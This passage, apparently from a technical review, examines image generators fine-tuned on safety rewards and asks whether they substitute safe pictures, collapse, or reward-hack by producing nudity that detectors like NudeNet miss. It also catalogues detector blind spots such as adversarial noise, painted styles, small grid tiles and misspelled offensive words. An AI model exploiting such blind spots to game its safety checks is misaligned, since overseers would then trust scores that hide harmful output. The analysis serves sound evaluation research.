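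The pattern of the noise can matter far more than its strength. Qu and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.01, a limit chosen to keep the change imperceptible. After random changes of this size, the five conventional detectors still correctly classified at least 99.9% of the pictures they had classified correctly before. When the team's strongest attack used each detector's own gradients to compute the changes, that share fell below 1% for all five. People presumably recognize the altered pictures as easily as the originals, although the team did not test this. Fine-tuning LLaVA into PerspectiveVision raised average accuracy over four kinds of noise from about 0.7 to 0.95 on UnsafeBench pictures.

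Blurring an image can raise its NudeNet harm score instead of lowering it. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on removing unwanted concepts from generators, lists blur that resembles censorship among the causes of NudeNet's false alarms.

### Paintings and cartoons

For artistic style, a rough comparison is possible. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on pornography and on two collections of art that people had identified as showing nudity. The figures are the shares that each detector flagged as unsafe.

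| Collection | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |
| 143 contemporary artworks that social media had censored | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |

NudeNet passed 92% of the WikiArt nudes and flagged the other 8%. Which of these results are errors depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Riccio and colleagues treat all artistic nudity as safe, so they count the flagged 8% as mistakes. A developer who wants no recognizable nudity would count the 92% as misses. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe when it is rendered as art, and they chose to judge the content regardless of its form.

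The collections differ in subject as well as style, since pornography is usually more explicit than a painted nude. Style alone probably doesn't explain the gap. About two-thirds of the contemporary artworks were photographs or photorealistic drawings, yet NudeNet flagged only about a third of that collection. The oil-painting test in UnsafeBench controls for subject, since painted versions were kept only if people could still recognize the original's content. Because of that selection, the test doesn't measure how often people recognize such content in paintings.

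Stylized pictures don't always evade detectors. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) reports that OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3 detected nudity better in cartoons than in photographs. Here too, the subjects differ, because the photographs show naked people in settings such as forests, streets and supermarkets, while the cartoons are pornographic and may be more explicit. A fair test would compare how people and detectors classify the same scene drawn in both styles.

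### Crops, grids and abstract forms

A tight crop can remove the features that help a detector find a body part, and a wide view can make the body part very small. None of the studies discussed here varies only the crop, so it is unknown how much cropping alone reduces detection or how it affects human recognition. The grids in UnsafeBench come closest to a test of small regions. Many detectors first shrink every picture to a fixed size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels for those that use CLIP. At that size, each picture in a four-by-four grid is only 56 pixels on a side. A person looking at the full-size grid can see much more detail, but UnsafeBench did not measure how well people recognized the content.

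The placement of the body may also affect what detectors flag. In the study by Riccio and colleagues, all three detectors flagged 5 of the 143 contemporary artworks in common and passed 55 in common. The two groups did not differ in how explicit they were, but the bodies in the flagged works tended to be more central, with fewer objects and artistic elements around them. Because the flagged group has only five works, this is little more than a lead for further research.

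The effect of abstraction is harder still to assess, because at some point people stop recognizing the content too. NudeNet flagged 13.4% of WikiArt's female nudes from 1800 to 1850 and 4.9% of those from 1950 to 2000. More abstract painting in the later period could explain part of the drop, but nobody graded the works for abstraction, and the share rose again to 7.9% after 2000. *VisualErase* found that NudeNet also flagged abstract textures that merely resembled a body. No measurements are available of how detection or human recognition changes as nudes become more abstract.

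In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared people and detectors on the same hateful pictures. Annotators immediately noticed the hateful message in 1,031 pictures, but Q16, the best of six moderation classifiers, flagged only about a quarter of them. The pictures it missed are clearly evasive images, though people had made them on purpose.

### Harmful words inside the picture

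Older generators could rarely write a legible word, but newer ones can put a slur or an obscene phrase on a sign. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues inserted 437 offensive words into 218 prompt templates for pictures with visible writing. They tested two image detectors on pictures from four generators, along with a third method that used character-recognition software to read the words in each picture and a toxic-text classifier to check them.

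| Generator | MultiHeaded | Stable Diffusion safety checker | Text reader and toxic-text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| SDXL | 7% | 27% | 50% |

The classifier recognized every word as offensive in the original prompts, so the misses in the last column arose either in the picture or in how the software read it. Small spelling mistakes misled the software even where people could still tell which word was meant. In a user study, participants recognized 78.7% of pictures with offensive words, and 76.4% when the words were misspelled. These percentages may refer to different pictures from those in the table, so the difference between the two sets of figures would not give a reliable evasion rate. Some misses could also be pictures in which the generator garbled the word beyond recognition.

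Kumar and colleagues then fine-tuned generators on pairs of pictures that differed only in one word, to make them draw a harmless word when the prompt contained an offensive one. Recognition of the offensive words fell to 26.6%. But recognition of harmless words also fell, from 83.4% to 55.4%, so part of the improvement came from text becoming less readable in general. Text checks alone would not have distinguished a successful replacement from illegible text.

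### Why a clear picture can mislead a detector

A picture can differ from a detector's training examples and still be easy for a person to understand. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector learned from real-world images, but according to Qu and colleagues, generated pictures tend to be noisier and more complex than real ones and often have a different style or layout. A person can usually recognize a body in an oil painting, whereas a detector trained on photographs may depend on skin texture or lighting that the painter has changed.

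Research on object recognition supports this explanation. In a series of controlled experiments, Robert Geirhos and co-authors had people and neural networks identify the same distorted or stylized pictures, and found that networks trained on ordinary photographs relied heavily on texture where people relied on shape. This fits the experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which an image classifier classified other animals as cats once they had cat-like textures. Detectors based on newer and larger models may depend less on texture, but measuring the difference would require a comparable experiment with nudity detectors.

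In the study of hateful pictures, the researchers attribute the misses to a related weakness in image encoders such as CLIP, which focus on the details of a scene and overlook the larger pattern. Captions may encourage this, because CLIP learns by matching pictures to captions, which usually describe the most noticeable objects. CLIP also computes one fixed embedding of a picture, whereas people can change how they look at it, for example by stepping back. Q16 and the Stable Diffusion safety checker rely on CLIP, so they may inherit this weakness. However, the experiment concerned hate messages and does not establish that nudity can escape them in this way.

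### Harmless pictures that detectors flag

False positives also distort training. When a safety reward wrongly penalizes a harmless picture, the generator becomes less likely to draw anything similar, whereas a filter would remove only that picture. At $\beta=0.1$, a harmless picture with a harm score of 0.70 would become about 665 times rarer relative to an equally harmless one scored 0.05.

*VisualErase* fine-tuned a generator to stop drawing nudity, then attacked it with 118 prompts designed to bring the nudity back. NudeNet flagged pictures for 36 of the prompts. A stricter automated rule, which combined NudeNet's scores with two questions to LlavaGuard, found recognizable explicit anatomy in none of them. The false alarms included blur, male torsos, covered people, unrelated objects, armour and puppets. On 83 pictures with known labels, the stricter rule had raised no false alarms but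 missed 4 of 19 explicit pictures, so it may also have missed some among the 118. Because the generator had already been fine-tuned against nudity, explicit pictures were rare, which made false alarms a large share of what NudeNet flagged.

Some subjects trigger more false alarms than others. In the WikiArt collection, NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones. All three detectors flagged the same 81 works, 75 of which showed at least one woman. A generator trained with such a detector as its reward could learn to draw women less often when a prompt allows either a man or a woman. Riccio and colleagues did not train a generator, so this is a prediction.

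Choosing a more permissive detector does not solve the problem. Private Detector flagged the smallest share of art in both collections, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. The researchers conclude that it flags nudity less often in general and is no better at telling art from pornography.

### From a blind spot to gaming

Most of these tests used pictures that a gallery's users posted, curators tagged, or researchers made to test a weakness, so the error rates do not measure how often a generator produces such pictures. Even a detector that passes 92% of painted nudes is a problem only if the generator paints nudes in response to prompts that matter. Showing that a generator has gamed a detector requires pictures from that generator before and after fine-tuning, and human judgements showing that evasive images have become more common.

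## What happened when generators were fine-tuned on safety rewards

In four experiments published between 2023 and 2026, researchers fine-tuned an image generator on a safety reward and reported what it drew afterwards. All four started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that readily draws nudity. In the published samples, the harm score fell mostly because the model drew safe substitutes, or because the pictures collapsed when little in the reward tied them to the prompt. It is harder to tell whether the models also drew harmful pictures that evaded the detectors, because the researchers rarely report systematically checking the pictures their detectors passed.

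### Swimsuits without people

Clark and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2023 and describe it in one paragraph of an appendix. They do not name the NSFW classifier they used for the reward, and they report the result for only one prompt, "swimsuit". Fine-tuning changed the images for that prompt from people wearing swimsuits to swimsuits laid flat. They give "swimsuit" as an example of an ambiguous prompt, which can mean the garment or a person wearing it, and they consider the garment alone safer.

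This is an easy case of substitution. The original model probably drew swimsuits laid flat sometimes, so training only had to make an existing kind of picture more common, much as it did when people disappeared from the farmers' market pictures. A prompt that explicitly asks for a nude would be a harder case because it has no innocent second meaning. The appendix doesn't report scores, the number of pictures or results from a second detector.

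It is also unclear how much harm there was to remove, since most people would call a person in a swimsuit harmless. *ASCG* (2026), a paper on using a classifier to suppress unwanted concepts, warns that nudity detectors can mistake swimwear and sports clothes for harmful content, and that these false alarms encourage over-suppression. If that happened here, fine-tuning replaced one harmless kind of picture with another and left users who wanted a beach scene worse off.

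### A reward built from NudeNet

In 2024, Han and colleagues used DDPO to train low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The reward combined weighted NudeNet scores with a CLIP score. Without the CLIP score, the pictures lost some quality and matched the prompt less closely. The researchers show this in sample pictures but give no measurements, so it is evidence of a partial collapse of unknown size.

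With both parts in the reward, NudeNet found no unsafe body part in 97.8% of the pictures generated from I2P's sexual prompts. Han and colleagues call this the nudity removal rate, but it is the share of all pictures that pass, and many pass without any fine-tuning. Their table has no figure for the original model. *ForceForget*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, uses the same formula and reports 78.3% for the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the original model was similar, training reduced the flagged share from about 22% to about 2%, which is a large improvement but smaller than "97.8% removal" implies.

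The next table compares the model with three methods that do not use a detector's score as a reward. The ordinary captions come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

| Method | Pictures that NudeNet passed, sexual prompts | CLIP score, sexual prompts | CLIP score, ordinary captions | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Not reported | 27.28 | 26.39 | 19.6 |
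| Han and colleagues | 97.8% | 26.05 | 26.25 | 24.6 |
| SalUn | 100% | 19.07 | 23.37 | 38.2 |
| ESD | 99.1% | 24.39 | 25.09 | 21.2 |
| SafeGen | 83.3% | 24.18 | 26.37 | 20.6 |

Fine-tuning on the safety reward only slightly reduced how well images matched their prompts, even for the sexual prompts, which makes widespread collapse unlikely. The FID rose by about five points, so the model's ordinary pictures changed somewhat. But the CLIP score cannot distinguish safe substitutes from evasive images, and neither measure is an independent check because both were part of the training reward.

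The same problem affects a new measure in the paper, which multiplies the CLIP score by one minus the highest NudeNet score in the picture. Suppose a stylized nude has a NudeNet score of 0.1 and a CLIP score of 30, while a safe substitute has scores of 0 and 25. The nude then scores higher on the new measure, with 27 to the substitute's 25. The fine-tuned model scored highest on I2P's sexual prompts, with 25.27 to ESD's 23.90, but on a separate list of explicit prompts it scored 15.00, behind three of the five other methods.

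Han and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt, a program that rewrites explicit prompts until a protected generator produces nudity, against their own model and two others. NudeNet flagged 3.3% of the pictures from their model, 6.8% of those from Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers generation away from unsafe concepts, and 18.7% of those from SafeGen. The researchers inspected the flagged pictures from their own model by eye and found that all were false alarms.

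That inspection shows that the 3.3% of images NudeNet flagged included false alarms. It doesn't show how much nudity NudeNet missed, because any images that evaded it would be among the other 96.7%, and the paper reports no inspection of those. The paper also reports no inspection of the flagged images from the competing models, some of which may also have been false alarms.

The paper also includes sample paintings, sketches, animations and sculptures, where one might expect evasive images. SafeGen had trouble with these prompts, while the model trained on NudeNet produced images that the researchers describe as safe and good quality. This is direct evidence of substitution in styles that detectors handle badly. But the researchers chose the examples and give no count, so it's unknown how typical they are.

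### Collapse without a safety reward

The other methods in the table show that a generator can produce useless pictures even without a detector to game. SalUn often produced unrelated clothed people, and sometimes did something similar for harmless prompts. ESD, which fine-tunes a model to erase a concept, produced a wood-like texture for many prompts. Neither method rewarded the model for a low NudeNet score, so a collapsed image after safety training is not in itself a sign of reward hacking. The training may only have damaged more of the model than its designers intended.

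SafeGen is designed to produce mosaics, but it also produces them when they aren't needed. Han and colleagues show four prompts without explicit wording for which SafeGen masked the whole picture. One was "beautiful woman", and another included the words "safe for work, no nudity".

NudeNet still flagged about 17% of SafeGen's pictures on I2P's sexual prompts. Some of these presumably show nudity that SafeGen failed to cover. Others could be false alarms, since *VisualErase* found that blur resembling censorship can trigger NudeNet. Without examining the flagged pictures, it is impossible to tell how much of SafeGen's low score comes from unsafe pictures and how much from NudeNet reacting to mosaics.

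### Training towards a clothed person

*ForceForget* scales its safety reward and an alignment reward for the desired substitute to the same range, then adds them. To compute the alignment reward, the captioning model BLIP first describes each generated picture, for example as "a nude woman with blond hair", and a word filter shortens this to "a woman with blond hair". The alignment reward is the sum of two CLIP scores, which measure how well the picture matches the filtered caption and how well it matches the fixed text "a photo of person wearing cloth".

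The paper also tests each reward alone. These are the results on 931 sexual prompts from I2P and 1,000 ordinary captions:

| Training round | Safety reward only: pictures passed | Safety reward only: CLIP score, ordinary captions | Alignment reward only: pictures passed | Alignment reward only: CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.8% | 31.05 | 91.9% | 31.15 |
| 20 | 90.1% | 30.64 | 92.5% | 31.05 |
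| 30 | 95.7% | 30.26 | 93.6% | 31.02 |
| 40 | 96.2% | 21.16 | 93.5% | 30.94 |
| 50 | 96.1% | 29.84 | 93.9% | 31.01 |

When trained on the safety reward alone, the generator produced images that gradually matched their prompts less well, as *ForceForget* predicts for a reward that ignores the prompt. The decline was small except in round 40, when the CLIP score fell by about nine points and then mostly recovered. The paper does not discuss that value, which could reflect a temporary collapse or a misprint. The CLIP scores were measured on harmless captions, so they do not show how well the images matched the sexual prompts.

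The last two columns are more relevant to gaming. The alignment reward contains no nudity detector, yet NudeNet passed 93.9% of the pictures, not far below the result with the safety reward alone. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts near the 78.3% reported for version 1.5, most of the improvement is possible without a detector's score to exploit. A reward that favours a clothed person produces substitution by design, though probably with less variety than a developer would like.

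Small differences between these runs are weak evidence. With equal weights for the two rewards, NudeNet passed 97.96% of the pictures after 60 rounds. When the researchers doubled the weight of the safety reward, the share fell to 81.95%, though one would expect it to rise. They report one run per setting, so chance could explain much of the drop.

*ForceForget* evaluates its fine-tuned models with detectors other than the classifier in its reward. Over 4,703 prompts from I2P, NudeNet found 810 body parts in the original model's pictures and 38 after fine-tuning. These totals include feet, bellies and armpits; the count for breasts, genitals and buttocks alone fell from 435 to 10. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model to avoid violence as well as nudity. A fine-tuned version of Q16 classified 35.6% of the pictures for sexual prompts as inappropriate before training and 13.2%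 afterwards. If the model had only learned to exploit the training classifier's own errors, its results on the other two detectors would probably not have improved this much.

The generator also kept much of its ability to draw people. *ForceForget* reports that a celebrity-recognition program identified the intended person in 90.7% of 2,750 portraits. Ordinary pictures suffered somewhat more, with the FID rising from 19.6 to 26.7. The paper's failure cases include harmless pictures of poor quality, and it notes that reinforcement learning can push a generator towards cartoons and illustrations. The overall result is mainly substitution, with some loss of quality.

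A harder test started from nude pictures. Image-to-image generation adds noise to an existing picture and then removes it, guided by a prompt, so the result keeps part of that picture. The researchers made 800 nude pictures with the original model and had the fine-tuned model turn each into five new ones for the prompt "a photo of a naked person". NudeNet passed 96.4% of the results, compared with less than 30% for each of five other methods. Since the starting pictures already contained nude bodies, the model must have covered them, replaced them or changed them into something NudeNet does not recognize. The paper's sample pictures suggest that it removed the nudity, but they are only a handful of the 4,000 results.

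### A reward that moves the prompt

The main reward in *SafeDiffusion-R1* compares each picture with a modified version of the prompt instead of using a nudity detector. It turns both into embeddings of length one with HPSv2, a CLIP-based model trained on people's choices between pictures.

Before training, the researchers write two lists of phrases, called anchors. The five safe ones include "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and the three unsafe ones include "pornographic material". They average the embeddings in each list and subtract the unsafe average $\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}$ from the safe average $\bar z_{\text{safe}}$. Scaled to length one, the difference is a safety direction:

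$$v=\frac{\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}}{\|\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}\|}.$$

During training, the program first checks whether the prompt's embedding $z_T$ points against this direction, that is, whether $z_T\cdot v$ is negative. If it does, the program treats the prompt as unsafe and moves its embedding towards safety:

$$z_T'=\frac{z_T+\alpha v}{\|z_T+\alpha v\|},\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

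The reward for a picture with embedding $z_I$ is then $r=z_I\cdot z_T'$. A safe prompt keeps its original embedding. The generator always receives the original prompt, and only the reward calculation uses the modified embedding. Training therefore teaches the model to answer an unsafe prompt with a picture that fits a safer version of it.

The formula can be rewritten to show what the reward still values:

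$$r=\frac{z_I\cdot z_T+0.5\,z_I\cdot v}{\|z_T+0.5v\|}.$$

The first term is the match with the original, unsafe prompt. The second is agreement with the safety direction, at half the weight. Suppose that $z_T\cdot v=-0.3$, so that the denominator is about 0.97, and consider three pictures with invented scores:

| Picture | Match with the prompt, $z_I\cdot z_T$ | Agreement with safety, $z_I\cdot v$ | Reward |
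|---|---|---|---|
| Plain nude | 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| Clothed person | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Nude whose embedding looks neutral | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The plain nude receives a much lower reward than the other two, as intended. But a nude that HPSv2 does not recognize as unsafe can score slightly higher than a clothed person, because it matches the original prompt better. Steering makes this less likely than a plain prompt-match reward would, but it does not remove the incentive. The relevant blind spots are those of HPSv2, a different kind of model from NudeNet.

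Training uses GRPO, with 16 pictures per prompt in the main experiments. All 16 start from the same noise and diverge because the denoising steps add randomness. The program converts their rewards into advantages and updates LoRA weights using the last 40 of the 50 steps. About 1,900 prompts ask for nudity, and over 7,100 harmless ones ask for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions.

The loss in *SafeDiffusion-R1* also includes a KL term, which uses the ratio between the current model's probabilities and those of the model that generated the batch. It therefore seems to limit the size of each update more than the total distance from the original generator. If so, the optimum in the invented example with the stylized nudes does not apply directly to this experiment, because that example uses a fixed reference model.

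The main version did well on harmless prompts, improving from 42.1% to 47.8% accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. Many training prompts resembled those in GenEval, which probably helped, but a version trained only on nudity prompts still reached 44.1%. On ordinary captions, the FID rose from 37.35 to 52.28. The researchers attribute this increase mainly to training on generated pictures, but it still indicates that the output changed noticeably.

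### What a purely negative reward produced

The clearest collapse occurred in an ablation in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that replaced the reward and compared the results. In the table, NudeNet's mean unsafe score is for nudity prompts, and lower is better.

| Reward | Harmless training prompts | NudeNet's mean unsafe score | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
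| CLIP match, positive for harmless prompts and negative for unsafe ones | 7,000 | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
| The same, plus a penalty from LLaVA | 7,000 | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
| CLIP match, negative only | None | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Steering reward | 7,000 | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

In the negative-only run, the reward rose as the picture's CLIP match with the unsafe prompt fell. A clothed person and a blurred surface could both earn a good reward, and the reward did not favour the person. The paper describes blur, collapsing colours and a loss of structure in pictures that matched neither safe nor unsafe text. This is reward hacking because the generator earned the reward without producing the safe, useful pictures the designers wanted.

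That reward did not include NudeNet, and NudeNet's low score was correct if the pictures contained no bodies. The run is therefore an example of collapse, not of a generator fooling NudeNet. A developer who looked only at NudeNet would still rate this model above the two that combined positive and negative CLIP match, although both had much better CLIP scores and FIDs. *ASCG* warns in general terms that people who evaluate with a detector alone can mistake semantic collapse for safety.

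*SafeDiffusion-R1* concludes that training needs positive anchors as well as negative ones. The ablation supports this but does not isolate the cause. The negative-only run used 1,500 nudity prompts and no harmless ones, whereas the steering run also used 7,000 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts could have preserved the model's general ability even if the reward for unsafe prompts had stayed negative-only. The paper also reports sudden large gradients early in the negative-only run, which alone could have damaged the model.

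Only the LLaVA run in the table includes a separate harm judgement in its reward. Whenever LLaVA classified a picture as matching an unsafe description, the reward fell by a fixed amount, for example 5 points. NudeNet's mean score was more than a third lower than with the same reward without LLaVA, while the CLIP score barely changed. Since NudeNet was a held-out detector, this suggests that the penalty removed some real nudity. The paper also reports occasional distorted pictures when LLaVA penalized borderline safe ones.

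*SafeDiffusion-R1* attributes the higher FID to a penalty that is abrupt and not differentiable. GRPO never differentiates the reward, so abruptness is the more plausible problem. The ablations used groups of four pictures. If three earn about 0.25 and the fourth loses 5 points because LLaVA rejects it, the advantages are about +0.58 for each accepted picture and −1.73 for the rejected one. If two of the accepted pictures differ by 0.05 in prompt match, their advantages differ by only about 0.02. One rejection can therefore leave almost no information in the advantages about which of the other pictures is best.

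Positive anchors do not guarantee good pictures either. One version used varied safe phrases written by ChatGPT, and its GenEval accuracy fell to 10.8%, about a quarter of the original model's. The paper calls this a collapse of utility but does not describe the pictures in detail. The low accuracy shows that they mostly failed to follow harmless instructions, which is a serious failure even if they were all safe.

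### Two versions and two detectors

The abstract of *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports that the method reduced NudeNet's detections to 15 and inappropriate content, as measured by Q16, to 18.07%. These are the best results of two different models, neither of which achieved both. The first comes from a version that uses only unsafe anchors, and the second from the main version.

| Measure on I2P prompts | Original model | Main version | Unsafe anchors only |
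|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts found by NudeNet | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Breasts, genitals and buttocks only | 304 | 4 | 3 |
| Inappropriate by Q16, overall | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Sexual prompts | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Violence prompts | 46.3% | 17.33% | 32.01% |
| Harassment prompts | 37.5% | 25.12% | 39.56% |
| Illegal-activity prompts | 40.0% | 26.00% | 40.44% |

On NudeNet, the unsafe-anchor version seems to do better than the main version by a factor of two, but almost all of the difference comes from feet, bellies and armpits. For the parts that most people would count as nudity, the counts are three and four in pictures from 4,703 prompts, which is no meaningful difference. By contrast, Q16 flags the unsafe-anchor version nearly twice as often as the main version.

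This is unlikely to mean that the generator learned to game NudeNet with pictures in which Q16 still detects the harm. NudeNet took no part in training, so the updates could not select its mistakes directly. The reward came from HPSv2, which, like Q16, is based on CLIP. Pictures that exploited HPSv2's errors would therefore be more likely to escape Q16 than NudeNet, but the results show the opposite.

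Overly narrow training explains more of the table. All three unsafe anchors in the default set describe sex or nudity, while the safe ones also mention violence, gore and weapons. Without the safe anchors, the reward contained little information about any harm other than nudity. As expected, Q16's results for harassment and illegal activity were then no better than the original model's. *SafeDiffusion-R1* offers a similar explanation, that an overly restrictive reward generalizes badly to other harms.

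The sexual prompts do not fit this explanation as well. Nudity was the target in both versions, yet Q16 flagged 27.18% of the pictures from one and 11.60% from the other. The unsafe-anchor version may have generated sexual content that NudeNet missed, such as suggestive pictures without exposed body parts. Q16 may also have reacted to something else, such as violence or distorted bodies, since the category describes the prompt rather than the picture. *UnsafeBench* concluded that Q16 does not cover sexual content. Testing these explanations would require looking at the pictures that Q16 flagged and NudeNet passed, and the paper reports no such review.

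Comparisons between papers are weaker still. *ForceForget* and *SafeDiffusion-R1* both ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 4,703 I2P prompts and used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6, but one counted 810 body parts and the other 646. Different random noise, generation settings or NudeNet versions could explain the gap. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) changed its NudeNet settings between tests. To match earlier work, it used version 2 with four body-part classes on one set of prompts, and version 3.4 with six classes and a threshold of 0.45 on others. For a newer generator it used a threshold of 0.6. Given this variation, the lead of *SafeDiffusion-R1* over its closest rival, 15 detections against 18, is far too small to matter.

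### Looking for evasive images

No study found so far has had people count how many images from a generator trained on a safety reward evade the classifier. Han and colleagues inspected only images that NudeNet had flagged, and the other three experiments rely on automatic scores and selected samples. Human counts would also be useful for methods that intervene during generation, such as the one in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which monitors the process and redirects unsafe prompts towards safe images.

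The experiment by Han and colleagues would be the most natural place to look for evasion. Their reward combined the two conditions that favour it in theory, a detector with known blind spots and a bonus for matching a sexual prompt. NudeNet passed 97.8% of the pictures, and prompt match stayed close to its original level. A reviewer could count how many pictures in a random sample of those that passed still show nudity, then do the same for the original model to see whether training had made such pictures more common.

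For one nudity prompt, *SafeDiffusion-R1* shows explicit content at training step 50, "conservative compositions" at step 200 and clothed people at step 600. The paper does not explain what made the compositions conservative. It could have been clothing, a different pose, or a crop that left out part of the body. A developer who stopped training as soon as the detector's score looked good might release a model that produces a different mix of pictures from the final one.

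*ForceForget* tested artistic prompts that can produce nudity without openly asking for it, including names of artists such as Gustav Klimt and phrases such as "painting of lust personification". NudeNet flagged 33.9% of the original model's pictures for these prompts and none of the fine-tuned model's. NudeNet can therefore detect some of the nudity that these prompts produce, but it missed 92% of the nudes in the WikiArt test by Riccio and colleagues, and reinforcement learning can make pictures more like cartoons or illustrations. The drop to zero could mean that the model now draws clothed figures, or that it draws some nudes in a style that NudeNet misses.

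## Checking with detectors and people outside the training loop

Han and colleagues trained their generator on NudeNet's scores, then used NudeNet to count how many of the generator's pictures were safe. This test is circular because a generator can lower its harm score by exploiting the detector's errors. The test can show that training failed if the score stays high, but a low score shows only that the generator learned to earn the reward.

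Knowing the detector's error rate doesn't solve the problem, because a rate measured on ordinary pictures no longer applies after fine-tuning. In the invented example with the stylized nudes, the detector misses 6 of every 96 harmful pictures before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at $\beta=0.1$, the same detector misses more than 99% of the harmful pictures that remain, because training removed the ones it recognized and left the others.

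Circularity can also affect methods that don't change the generator's weights. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used NudeNet both to steer generation and to grade the results, and acknowledges that this could bias the evaluation. The researchers therefore graded the images again with a separate NSFW classifier. The two detectors' results differed in places, but the method still did better than its competitors.

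### A policy that steers a frozen generator

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* includes a more extensive check of this kind. The paper keeps the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 unchanged and trains a small policy network to intervene while each picture is forming. The policy has about 0.8 million parameters for versions 1.5 and 2.0 and 0.9 million for version 3.0.

The safety signal comes from two detectors, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation model:

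$$s=0.4\,s_{\text{NudeNet}}+0.6\,s_{\text{OpenAI}}.$$

Running both on every half-finished picture would be slow, so the researchers trained a smaller network, called a probe, to predict the combined score. The probe works directly on the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion builds a picture. They trained it on 5,000 generation runs with no intervention.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy acts at nine of the 50 denoising steps. Each time, it receives the probe's score and some summary statistics, and chooses a number $a_t$ between 0 and 1. The program then changes the generator's noise estimate to

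$$\tilde\epsilon_t=\epsilon_t-3a_td_t.$$

The direction $d_t$ contains only the components that the user's prompt and a fixed unsafe prompt push the same way. The generator runs as usual when $a_t=0$, and suppression is strongest when $a_t=1$.

The policy earns reward when the probe's score falls from one intervention to the next, and loses reward for strong interventions and for moving away from the original picture. It also receives a final reward for the finished picture's aesthetic quality and prompt match, minus the combined score from the two full detectors. Training used 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 ordinary captions.

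The researchers tested with 647 other I2P prompts, both in their original form and rewritten with four known attack methods. They counted a picture as inappropriate if its combined score exceeded 0.5, then repeated the evaluation with Q16, which was not part of the reward. The table gives the share of inappropriate pictures and includes SAFREE, a method that steers generation without training, for comparison.

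| Generator and prompts | Training detectors: unmodified | Training detectors: with policy | Q16: unmodified | Q16: with policy | Q16: SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, ordinary | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| SD 1.5, attacks | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| SD 2.0, ordinary | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| SD 2.0, attacks | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| SD 3.0, ordinary | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
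| SD 3.0, attacks | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Q16's figures fell by at least as much as the training detectors' figures in every row. They should have fallen much less if the policy had mainly exploited errors peculiar to the training detectors. The lead over SAFREE is less certain, since it ranges from zero to five percentage points and each figure has a margin of error of about three points.

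For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, the paper gives 24 figures for the unmodified generators and five competing methods, and every figure is exactly 0.02 higher under Q16 than under the training detectors. The results should be replicated, because two different detectors would not normally differ by the same amount each time and the paper does not explain the pattern.

The Q16 results are also a weak check on nudity, because only 100 of the 647 ordinary test prompts are in I2P's sexual category and the paper does not break the results down by category. The training detectors can miss nudity too, because NudeNet contributes only 0.4 of the combined score. A picture with the highest possible NudeNet score still counts as safe if OpenAI's score is below about 0.17. The paper reports no human review that could show how often this happened.

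*Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) warns that Q16 may overestimate the share of unsafe pictures by flagging borderline safe ones. The drop from 0.43 to 0.20 is therefore more informative than the 0.20 alone.

### What happened to the probe

Optimization could also exploit the probe, which only approximates the two detectors, so the researchers tested it again on generation runs that the trained policy had altered. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe example above a random safe one, and guessing would give 0.5. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.94, and its miss rate rose from 0.04 to 0.06.

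The miss rate may have risen by half because the policy had begun to produce more pictures that the probe gets wrong, but unfamiliar pictures alone could have the same effect. Either way, the change is small, and the full detectors still scored each finished picture during training. Deliberate attacks raised the miss rate more. The strongest, which took the whole control system into account, raised it to 0.17 and lowered the AUROC to 0.83.

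These tests compare the probe with NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation model, not with human judgments. If an evasive image misled both detectors and also got a low score from the probe, the test would count that score as correct. The paper acknowledges that the probe inherits the biases and gaps of the detectors it learned from.

### What a frozen generator can show

This policy had little room for gaming because it could only choose how strongly to suppress a direction that the researchers had defined. It could not teach the generator a new painting style or an invisible pattern that misleads NudeNet. Fine-tuning allows many more ways to lower the score because it changes the generator's own weights or adds new ones. The Q16 results are therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned generator would game the classifier as little as this policy did.

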